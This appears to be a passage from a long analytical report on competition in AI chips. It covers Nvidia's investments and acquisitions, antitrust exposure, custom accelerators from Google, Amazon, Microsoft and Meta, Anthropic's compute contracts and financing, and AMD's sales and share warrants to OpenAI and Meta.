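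Nvidia would be "double exposed" in a slump, in Kisner's words, because its chip sales and the value of its stakes would fall together. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its pre-tax profit in the six months to July, but only $1.8 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia also couldn't sell most of its listed shares quickly, since temporary restrictions on sale covered $36.9 billion of the $47.7 billion it held in July.

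### Groq and Hugging Face

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license the start-up Groq's technology and hire its top executives rather than buy the company. The US Justice Department has reportedly been examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Companies must notify the US government before large purchases of shares or assets, but generally not before taking a non-exclusive licence or hiring people.

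Nvidia lists the money it still owes under its licence with Groq as "accrued purchase consideration", an accounting term for the price of an acquisition. That amount fell from $3.9 billion in January to just under $1 billion in July. The label is weak evidence that the deal was an acquisition under competition law, because accounting rules define the term differently. Whether Groq can still develop rival chips matters more for competition. The agreement allows Groq to license its technology to others, but the executives who led the company now work for Nvidia.

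Nvidia, already an investor in Hugging Face, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company outright for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face runs a site where developers share open AI models and datasets, and maintains software that many of them use to load and run the models. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employee retention. The companies hope to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

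Justice Department officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt competitors. A similar concern ended Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals license. Nvidia agreed to the purchase in 2020, but the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it, arguing that Nvidia could restrict rivals' access to the designs. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022.

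Nvidia would have a strong motive to favour its own chips at Hugging Face. A 1% rise in its data-centre sales would be worth over $4 billion a year, a third of the purchase price. It is less certain that Nvidia could favour its chips, because developers can copy open models to other sites and might leave if the service became worse for users of AMD or Google chips. Leaving would be harder for teams whose own programs depend on Hugging Face's software.

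The companies have pledged that Hugging Face will stay independent and "compute-agnostic", meaning it won't favor Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Hugging Face could support every chip and still treat them unequally, for example by preparing a new model for Nvidia's GPUs on release day and for AMD's a month later. It can also see which models are becoming popular and may learn about competitors' software before its release, so Nvidia could benefit from this information even if the service didn't change. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, where the choice of chip directly affects Nvidia's sales. A regulator could make the pledge a binding condition, with rules on release dates and data. Otherwise, competitors would have to rely largely on Nvidia's goodwill.

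### When dominance becomes unlawful

A high market share is legal in itself. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, which the Supreme Court has interpreted since 1966 to mean having monopoly power and gaining or keeping it by some means other than a better product, business skill or luck. EU law similarly allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse its position.

Nvidia's market share and margins would help a US regulator show that it has monopoly power. It would be harder to identify conduct that shuts out rivals, show that it harmed competition and not only one competitor, and answer any evidence from Nvidia that customers benefited. The shortage of AI chips makes harm difficult to prove, because rivals that sold every chip they could make did not obviously lose sales because of Nvidia's contracts. A regulator could respond that the contracts discouraged rivals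 from reserving more factory capacity.

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. Nvidia is suspected of using demand for its GPUs to sell networking equipment. A regulator would first have to show that these are separate products. Nvidia can point out that a rack works faster when one company designs both, and that customers can buy the parts separately. The second argument would be weak if customers who bought only the GPUs had to wait much longer for them.

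Loyalty discounts can exclude a rival even when they look small. Suppose a buyer needs 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each and could move only 20,000 of them to another supplier this year. If Nvidia offered 5% off the whole order for buying everything from Nvidia, the total would be $2.85 billion. Buying only 80,000 GPUs from Nvidia at full price would cost $2.4 billion, leaving $450 million for the other 20,000. The rival would therefore have to charge no more than $22,500 per chip, 25% below Nvidia's full price, to match that offer.

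Whether such an offer is unlawful depends partly on costs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, so a rival with a similar chip and similar costs could charge $22,500 and still earn a large margin on each one. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of a €1.06 billion fine against Intel over loyalty rebates. A lower court had annulled the fine after finding serious faults in the European Commission's analysis of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the rebates.

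During a shortage, Nvidia could also reward loyal customers by delivering their chips first. Unlike a discount, this would not appear on an invoice, and Nvidia could have innocent reasons for serving one customer first, for example because its data center is finished and has power. To prove favoritism, investigators would need internal messages or a pattern of delays after customers bought from competitors.

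Exclusive contracts raise the foreclosure problem most directly. At the Ohio site, for example, rivals can't win business by offering a better chip. US courts consider how much of the market such contracts close to rivals and for how long, and they have seldom ruled against contracts that close less than about 30% to 40% of it. One site is probably well below that share, but a regulator could count all of Nvidia's similar contracts together.

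The Clayton Act lets US authorities challenge an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so they don't have to wait for harm or prove a monopoly. This makes the Hugging Face deal easier to challenge than Nvidia's sales practices. The law also covers deals that companies did not have to report, so authorities could still challenge the Groq deal even though its structure may have avoided an advance review.

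### The open investigations

The Justice Department began its broader investigation under President Biden. According to Stan, it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. The department hasn't publicly accused Nvidia of breaking the law. In October, it declined to discuss Hugging Face but said it would keep prioritising "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That statement is a hint that antitrust enforcement may have to compete with other political aims.

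China's case has a narrower legal basis. When its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it barred Nvidia from tying GPUs to networking equipment and required it to supply both to Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law and continued the investigation. A breach of merger conditions is easier to prove than an abuse of dominance. But US export controls stop Nvidia from selling some products in China, so part of the dispute may concern sales that Nvidia could not legally make.

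French investigators searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In its 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA and of possible supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination by chip suppliers. It also expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in specialised clouds such as CoreWeave. These concerns suggest a case based on preferential supply and foreclosure, though the opinion addressed the industry and did not charge Nvidia. The investigation is still open, and The Next Web has described it as nearing its end.

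In late 2024, the European Commission asked companies whether Nvidia bundles GPUs with networking equipment, which would be a sign of tying. Regulators ask such questions before opening a formal case, and often they never open one. In December 2024, the Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among GPUs.

### The change of chief executive

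Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board appointed Kress as his interim replacement. Nvidia told customers it expected its commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. On 23 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had returned to the post.

Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia's shares fell 12% to 14% when trading opened on the day Huang resigned, then narrowed the loss to about 4% by midday. They rose sharply after his reinstatement, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026).

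The effect on customers is less clear. Between the resignation and the return, The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and other rivals were already winning over customers and that the departure would probably strengthen the trend. Huang's quick return removed much of the reason for that forecast. Large buyers also order chips many months ahead, so 11 days gave them little time to change suppliers.

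Kisner had expected Kress to keep investing in the industry, slightly more cautiously than Huang, but Kress had little chance to change the strategy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the changes had not stopped the takeover. Some governance changes at Nvidia remain. Harvey Jones stays on as the board's first chair, a new committee of independent directors oversees export controls and national security, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes are more likely to affect where Nvidia sells its chips than how it finances its customers.

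## Chips designed by or for the largest buyers

Nvidia's largest customers buy enough accelerators to justify the cost of designing their own. Google started first, mainly to avoid building more data centres. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used Google's voice search for three minutes a day, running the neural networks behind it on ordinary processors would require about twice as many data centres. Google designed its own chip, the TPU, and was using the first version by 2015.

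Nvidia's prices now give the largest buyers a stronger reason to develop their own chips. At a gross margin of about 75%, a hyperscaler that spends $20 billion a year with Nvidia pays $15 billion more than the products cost Nvidia to supply. The hyperscaler also knows roughly which models it will run next year, so its engineers can leave out features that only other customers need. Once it has a working chip, it can recover some of the design cost by renting or selling chips to outsiders, in competition with Nvidia.

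### The make-or-buy calculation

Suppose a chip costs F to design and c to make, and does a fraction r of the work of an Nvidia GPU with price P. Each custom chip then replaces Nvidia hardware worth rP and saves rP − c. The number of chips the buyer needs before it recovers the design cost is

N = F / (rP − c).

If a custom chip costs $1 billion to design and $12,000 per unit, and has half the performance of a $35,000 Nvidia chip, each unit replaces $17,500 of Nvidia hardware and saves $5,500. The buyer would recover the design cost after about 182,000 chips. This break-even volume depends heavily on the custom chip's relative performance.

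| Relative performance | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | $250 | 4 million |
| 0.4 | $2,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | $5,500 | 182,000 |
| 0.6 | $9,000 | 111,000 |
| 0.8 | $16,000 | 62,500 |

A weak compiler alone could cause a drop from 0.5 to 0.4, which would nearly triple the break-even volume. Below about 0.34, the chip never breaks even because it costs more than the hardware it replaces.

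A low price per chip isn't enough if the chip is slow, because each chip also takes up part of a server, a network, a building and a power supply. If these cost h per chip for both designs, the saving becomes r(P + h) − (c + h). With h at $10,000, the saving at a relative performance of 0.5 falls from $5,500 to $500, and the break-even volume rises to 2 million chips. At 0.8, the saving falls only from $16,000 to $14,000.

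The design cost also recurs, because a custom chip has to keep up with Nvidia's yearly releases. Some designs arrive late or never reach volume production. If half of a company's designs fail, each successful one has to recover $2 billion, and the break-even volume doubles. Only a handful of companies buy enough accelerators to make this a reasonable bet.

### What the design partners do

Most of these companies work with a partner to take a chip from idea to factory. Google decides what its TPU should compute and how it should connect to other chips. Broadcom turns that into a physical layout of billions of transistors, adds circuits it has already tested, such as those that send data between chips at high speed, and arranges manufacture and packaging at TSMC. An error in the layout can delay a chip by months, because the foundry has to start again with corrected patterns, so buyers pay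 well for a partner that has done the job many times.

The partner usually earns an engineering fee and then a margin on every chip. At Broadcom's 60% gross margin, about $7,200 of the $12,000 that Google pays for a v7 TPU is gross profit. A partner that accepted a 40% margin would charge $8,000 for the same chip, saving Google $4 billion on a million chips.

Google has brought in a second partner to design its TPUs. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote in November that the Taiwanese company MediaTek is the sole design supplier for TPUs from the ninth generation, while Broadcom leads the more profitable 8i design, according to *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金* (黃, 2026).

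Marvell, another American chip company, worked with Amazon on Trainium2. Amazon's Annapurna Labs does more of the design than most customers do, so a partner has less work to charge for. Broadcom is in a stronger position than Marvell because it also works on Meta's and OpenAI's chips. Broadcom's AI revenue, including networking chips, was about $20 billion in the fiscal year to November 2025, its last full reported year.

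### Google's TPU

The first TPU only ran models that had already been trained. Its core was a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The chip loaded weights into the grid and passed the inputs from one multiplier to the next, so each input it fetched took part in 256 multiplications. This design saves energy and omits much of the circuitry that a GPU needs to schedule thousands of threads, but it is less flexible. For example, a table of weights 300 columns wide needs a second pass through the grid, which uses only 44 of the 256 columns.

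Google added support for training with the second-generation TPU in 2017 and began renting TPUs to cloud customers the next year. The eighth generation, launched in 2026, comes as two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

Google clearly uses enough TPUs to recover the cost of designing them. Epoch AI's ownership data show that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and that TPUs accounted for the lead. By the formula above, a $12,000 v7 TPU with 92% of the peak speed of a $37,000 Blackwell GPU would save about $22,000. At that rate, Google would recover a $1 billion design cost after about 45,000 chips, or five full pods. The $12–13 billion it spent on TPUs in 2025 would buy about a million v7s.

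Independent estimates agree that TPUs are cheaper, but the size of the saving depends on which costs they include. On chip prices alone, the v7 is about 65% cheaper than Blackwell per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's figures. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated the total cost of ownership, which adds servers, networks, buildings and power. By that estimate, a v7 costs Google about 44% less than a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system, or roughly 39% less for the same peak speed. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic, which also pays Google's margin, saves about 30% per chip.

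A customer saves the full 30% only if its software uses the TPU as efficiently as it would use the GPU. If it gets a quarter less work out of each TPU, its cost per unit of work is 0.70 / 0.75, or 93% of Nvidia's, and the saving falls to 7%.

#### From renting to selling

Google began selling TPUs as a result of its work with Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to 1 million of them. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic would rent about 600,000 through Google's cloud and get the other 400,000 from Broadcom in finished racks. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced a further expansion of multiple gigawatts, starting in 2027 and again split between Google's cloud and Broadcom.

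Google delivered the first TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and booked its first revenue from them. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent Alphabet, expected only a small part of the revenue from existing agreements to come in 2026 and "the vast majority" in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

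TPU systems were already "a meaningful contributor" to growth at Google Cloud in the third quarter, when its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google hasn't published how much they contributed. Cloud revenue rose by $5.9 billion between the second and third quarters, and TPU systems supplied only part of that increase. The whole increase equals about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for its latest quarter.

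Orders for later years look much larger. Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts reached $561 billion at the end of September, and Ashkenazi expects slightly more than 55% of it to become revenue within 24 months. Most of the backlog is for cloud services, so it is a poor measure of TPU sales alone. Kuo wrote that new orders from OpenAI and Anthropic now make it possible to forecast TPU shipments as far out as 2029.

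Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that TPUs had about 100 significant customers. According to 黃, Kurian named Anthropic, Apple, the California Institute of Technology and the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading. Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI will offer TPU systems to their own customers. This matters for small buyers because most of the specialised clouds they rent from have offered only Nvidia chips.

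Meta may become the most telling customer for Google's TPUs, because it has its own chip and is one of Nvidia's largest buyers. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing using TPUs in its own data centres from 2027, and in February 2026 that it had signed a multibillion-dollar deal to rent them from Google.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs in 2015 and took a different approach from Google's, making Trainium2 a small, cheap chip. It has about 27% of a Blackwell GPU's peak speed, so each one replaces about $9,900 of Nvidia hardware. At SemiAnalysis' cost estimate of $4,000, each chip saves Amazon $5,900, so about 170,000 chips would cover a $1 billion design cost. Amazon had over 1.4 million by February 2026, about eight times that number.

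That result somewhat overstates Trainium2's advantage, because a buyer needs nearly four Trainium2 chips to match one Blackwell GPU. If each chip of either kind needed $8,000 of servers, networks and buildings, Amazon's saving would disappear. But a Trainium2 costs less to house than a Blackwell GPU, which uses far more power, so the true saving lies between the two calculations.

Trainium3, which Amazon made available in December 2025, is closer to Nvidia's systems in design, with up to 144 chips linked through switches. Its peak 8-bit speed is about twice that of Trainium2 and half that of a Blackwell GPU. Amazon has said that Trainium4 will support Nvidia's NVLink, so it may spend some of what it saves on GPUs on Nvidia's networking technology.

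Almost all outside demand for Trainium came from Anthropic until February 2026, when OpenAI committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity in a deal that also included an Amazon investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The investment makes the commitment weaker evidence that OpenAI chose Trainium freely, just as Nvidia's stakes in its customers weaken the evidence from their purchases. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports Kurian's claim in September that Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscale rival's, though he had a commercial interest in making that claim.

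### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023. Its successor, an inference chip called Maia 200, was late. Microsoft introduced it in January 2026, when it was already running in a data centre in Iowa, and said it delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company then owned.

Meta first used its accelerator, MTIA, to rank posts and advertisements, a narrow task that it performs on an enormous scale. In March 2026 it announced four more versions. The first was in production, and Meta expected to deploy the last two, designed for generative AI inference, in 2027. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

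OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would build 10 gigawatts of accelerators to OpenAI's design. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

| Chip | In service | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents at Google at the end of 2025 | Multiple gigawatts for Anthropic from 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium | Over 1.4 million Trainium2 by February 2026; Trainium3 since December 2025 | Trainium4 |
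| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200 since January 2026; number unpublished | More data centres |
| Meta MTIA | Chips for ranking and recommendation; number unpublished | Two generative AI chips for 2027 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | First racks due in the second half of 2026 | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |

The gigawatts announced in chip deals are poor evidence of future market share. Nvidia and OpenAI, for example, replaced their 10-gigawatt plan within five months with a much smaller investment. OpenAI has also reportedly ordered TPUs, which suggests that it isn't relying only on its own chip.

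### How Anthropic combines three kinds of chip

Anthropic is the best public test of whether a leading developer can work without relying on Nvidia. When it announced its 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom, it said that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and that Amazon is its main training partner. It has since added AMD's GPUs.

Anthropic manages these chips "as a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Its software decides which job runs on which chip, and the company told investors that this software took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer that spends a hundredth as much on computing would struggle to justify building similar software.

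Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic did not divide this spending by chip, but given that split, the roughly one million Trainium2 chips that Amazon runs for it are probably doing a good deal of research and training.

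#### The commitments

Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus. These are the largest commitments with named suppliers.

| Supplier | Main chips | Commitment | Period | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | $11 billion |
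| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion of leases | Five years per lease | $32 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion |

The minimums and the first three yearly averages come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure assumes that all the leases run at once, and the SpaceX figure assumes full delivery at $3.1 billion a month. The rows measure different things, so they shouldn't be added up. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, an amount it leaves out of its table of obligations.

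About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either comes with a right to terminate or depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as securing financing or a site. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this amount after September 2027.

Anthropic relies on Nvidia more than its long-term contracts suggest. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the company's $9.9 billion compute bill in the quarter to September went on short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received just over $5.0 billion that quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these are the same payments, about half of Anthropic's compute spending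 that quarter went on Nvidia GPUs supplied by SpaceX.

Nvidia's share of its computing power would have been smaller, since Nvidia capacity was the most expensive it bought. Even so, the episode shows an advantage of Nvidia's that chip cost comparisons miss. Many companies own Nvidia GPUs, so a developer that has underestimated its needs can rent more within months. TPUs and Trainium chips each have a single supplier, and the developer usually has to order them long in advance.

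#### Who lends the money

Anthropic's chip suppliers also finance it, much as Nvidia finances its own customers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion and will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones.

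Broadcom's support is the most unusual. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent on the equipment it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

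Other lenders have also financed TPU purchases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal, syndicated by Apollo and Blackstone, in which a separate company borrows to buy TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast puts Anthropic's total off-balance-sheet debt of this kind at $71 billion, with Broadcom supporting the resale value of the chips behind roughly $30 billion of it. If the market price of old TPUs fell sharply, Broadcom could lose money on that guarantee just as its sales of new ones were slowing.

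### How an alternative lowers Nvidia's price

A buyer with a finished design can save money even if it replaces very few Nvidia chips. Its next custom chip costs c + h to make and install, so it has no reason to pay more for an Nvidia GPU than

P* = (c + h) / r − h.

With the earlier assumptions ($12,000 for the chip and $10,000 for its surroundings), P* is $34,000 at a relative performance of 0.5. If Nvidia charges $35,000, a buyer could gain a discount of only $1,000 per GPU by threatening to switch. At a relative performance of 0.8, P* falls to $17,500, and Nvidia would have to halve its price to keep the buyer.

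If designing its own chip won a buyer a 10% discount on a million GPUs at $35,000 each, the buyer would save $3.5 billion. That is more than three times the assumed design cost, and the buyer would save it even if it never put the chip into service. Nvidia's margins leave ample room for such discounts, but a discount for one large customer encourages others to start designing chips too. Nvidia therefore has reason to make its concessions in ways that other customers cannot easily copy.

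SemiAnalysis claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before using any TPUs. That is an outside estimate, and Nvidia's prices have moved much less. Google and Amazon have had their own chips for years, yet hyperscalers get only a modest discount on Blackwell racks, and Nvidia's gross margin is still near 75%.

The shortage explains part of this. Nvidia has other customers waiting, and a buyer can threaten to switch only if it has reserved the memory and packaging for its own chips. Concessions may also be reaching customers as investments, guarantees and earlier deliveries, which don't show up in the price of a GPU. In theory, buyers with their own chips should be able to bargain for discounts, but those discounts would be much easier to see if supply caught up with demand.

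### Do these chips suit only their owners?

Some of these chips are designed around their buyers' own workloads. The first TPU ran Google's own models, and Meta's early chips do a job that few other companies have. A chip designer who knows the workload will leave out whatever it doesn't need, including features that an outside customer may need.

The objection has become much weaker for TPUs. Apple trained language models on them in 2024, and the customers Kurian named included AI laboratories, trading firms and a university. Large language models from different developers spend most of their time on the same few operations, so a chip Google designed for Gemini can also train Claude. Google now adapts its systems for outsiders too. On 9 November 2026, it introduced two configurations after customers asked for better protection of data during processing and more capacity for large workloads,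 according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026).

A hundred significant customers is still far fewer than Nvidia has. Many of the hundred have strong engineering teams, and the specialised clouds that serve smaller companies see almost no demand for TPUs. Trainium has a narrower customer base, with two AI laboratories that Amazon has invested in. The objection still holds for Maia and MTIA, because Microsoft and Meta use them mainly for their own services.

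### A new set of dependencies

A developer that leaves Nvidia for TPUs depends on Google for the chips, the compiler and often the data centre. Google also builds competing models. Asked how Google divides its limited supply, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the first priority was "making sure we are allocating what we need to compete at the frontier".

Anthropic warned investors of this, Forlini reports, saying that the cloud companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about Anthropic's business that would help them compete with it. Nvidia is more expensive, but it sells to every leading laboratory and earns very little from its own models, so it has less reason to hold any of them back. The suppliers' shares in Anthropic give them little formal control. They hold mostly non-voting stock, and their agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99%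 and Amazon's at 12%, though each can waive its own cap.

The contracts restrict Anthropic more than the shares do. It owes Google and Amazon the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. After the first months of 2027, by contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements for SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave more easily, but it could also lose a large part of its capacity at a bad time.

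Several of the largest buyers increasingly depend on Broadcom. It supplies TPUs to Google and Anthropic, and works with Meta and OpenAI on their own chips. According to 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026), Broadcom said on its September conference call that Anthropic alone needs 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. A delay at Broadcom could therefore hold up several of Nvidia's rivals at once, and all of them still need TSMC.

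Anthropic has responded by arranging for its buildings and chips separately. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners develop and run data centres for it, and Anthropic leases the accelerators later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that a building leased today can take whichever chips are available when it is ready. Some of the power and facility contracts run for 20 years and the Broadcom leases for five, so Anthropic could change suppliers several times within the life of one site if the power and cooling suit the new racks.

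## AMD, Intel and the start-ups that sell to anyone

Google could put its first TPUs straight into its own data centres. AMD, Intel and the chip start-ups have no such guaranteed customer, so they must persuade each buyer to test a new chip, adapt its software and trust that the next generation will arrive on time. They are also competing with Nvidia, which has plenty of room to cut its prices.

Nvidia's gross margin is near 75%, so it could halve its prices and still keep a margin of about 50%. AMD's adjusted gross margin was 56% in the third quarter of 2026, so halving its prices would leave only 12%. These are averages for whole companies, and AMD's includes chips for PCs and game consoles, but Nvidia has much more room to cut prices.

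Nvidia still has good reason not to start a general price war. A 10% cut on all its data-centre sales would have cost it $10.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than AMD's entire data-centre revenue. A private discount for one customer about to leave costs far less. A merchant vendor therefore risks spending months helping a buyer test its chips, only for the buyer to use the results to get better terms from Nvidia.

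### AMD's chips and sales

AMD sells its accelerators as Instinct. The MI355X, launched in 2025, usually comes in servers of eight. Its successor, the MI455X, goes into the Helios rack, which holds 72 of them. AMD told investors in November 2025 that Helios would arrive in the third quarter of 2026, and it did. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first racks running. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to begin shipping systems in the fourth quarter, which matters for buyers too small to deal with AMD directly.

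Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that the MI455X leads in arithmetic speed and memory capacity. According to the AI-assisted translation of the call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), she also said that Helios leads in memory bandwidth, but the announced specifications put Nvidia's Rubin GPU about 12% ahead in bandwidth. AMD has a clearer lead in scientific computing, where simulations, unlike AI models, need 64-bit numbers. A related chip, the MI430X, will power LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer planned for the second half of 2027.

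AMD doesn't publish its accelerator revenue separately. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) gives data-centre revenue of $8.546 billion for the quarter to 26 September 2026, up 97% from a year earlier, but this includes server CPUs. AMD expects AI revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, so accelerators must have brought in less than half of the third-quarter total, or under about $4.3 billion. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the closest matching quarter.

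AMD's accelerator sales also appear to have grown more slowly than the business as a whole. Su said that server CPU sales to both cloud companies and enterprises had more than doubled. Since the whole business grew by 97%, the rest of it must have grown by less than that. Nvidia's total revenue grew by 103% over nearly the same period, so AMD's accelerators were probably losing a little ground. AMD had only just begun to ship the MI455X, so the timing was unfavourable.

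AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its accelerators in 2027. AMD forecasts that its total revenue will grow by more than 80% that year and that data centres will supply over 80% of the total. That would raise revenue from about $52 billion in 2026 to at least $94 billion, including $75 billion from data centres. AMD's data-centre business, including CPUs, would still be only about a tenth the size of Nvidia if Nvidia meets its own forecast. AMD also says that demand exceeds its supply of components.

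### What the OpenAI warrant is worth

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that only the first gigawatt is a binding commitment. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is the right to buy up to 160 million newly issued shares at one cent each. Meta received a warrant of the same size with its own 6-gigawatt agreement in February 2026.

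OpenAI earns the right to the shares in stages. The first stage follows the delivery of 1 gigawatt of MI450-series chips. For the last stage, OpenAI and its partners must have bought 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price must have reached $600. Each stage also has technical and commercial conditions, and OpenAI loses the right to any shares it hasn't earned by 5 October 2030. AMD blacked out the full schedule in the public version, so a value per gigawatt can only be an average.

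That average is about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt (160 million divided by 6). AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the announcement and at $484 on 3 November 2026.

| AMD share price | Whole warrant | Per gigawatt | Share of a $20 billion sale | Share of a $40 billion sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $165 | $26.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 22% | 11% |
| $484 | $77.4 billion | $12.9 billion | 65% | 32% |
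| $600 | $96.0 billion | $16.0 billion | 80% | 40% |

The last two columns treat the warrant as a discount on a gigawatt of equipment, though the price of that equipment is uncertain. Nvidia estimates that it could earn $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin, including networking and CPUs. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, cites a Reuters figure of up to $60 billion over five years for Meta's purchases. If that covered all 6 gigawatts, AMD would charge only $10 billion for each, and the warrant would be worth more than the chips at the November share price. The $60 billion more likely excludes some of the equipment or some of the gigawatts.

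OpenAI also could not collect the full $77.4 billion at a share price of $484, because the last stage requires $600. AMD's shares have passed $600 at least briefly, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but the price is only one of the conditions. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) reports that neither Meta nor OpenAI had earned any shares by 26 September.

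Even with these qualifications, the discount is large, and AMD hardly disguises it. The warrant is described in its own text as a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes.

### Why AMD pays in shares

A comparable cash discount would immediately reduce AMD's gross margin. If a gigawatt of chips sells for $20 billion and costs AMD $8.8 billion, a 30% discount cuts the margin from 56% to 37%. Every other customer could also ask for the lower price. The warrant uses no cash, and AMD issues the shares only after the customer has bought the chips.

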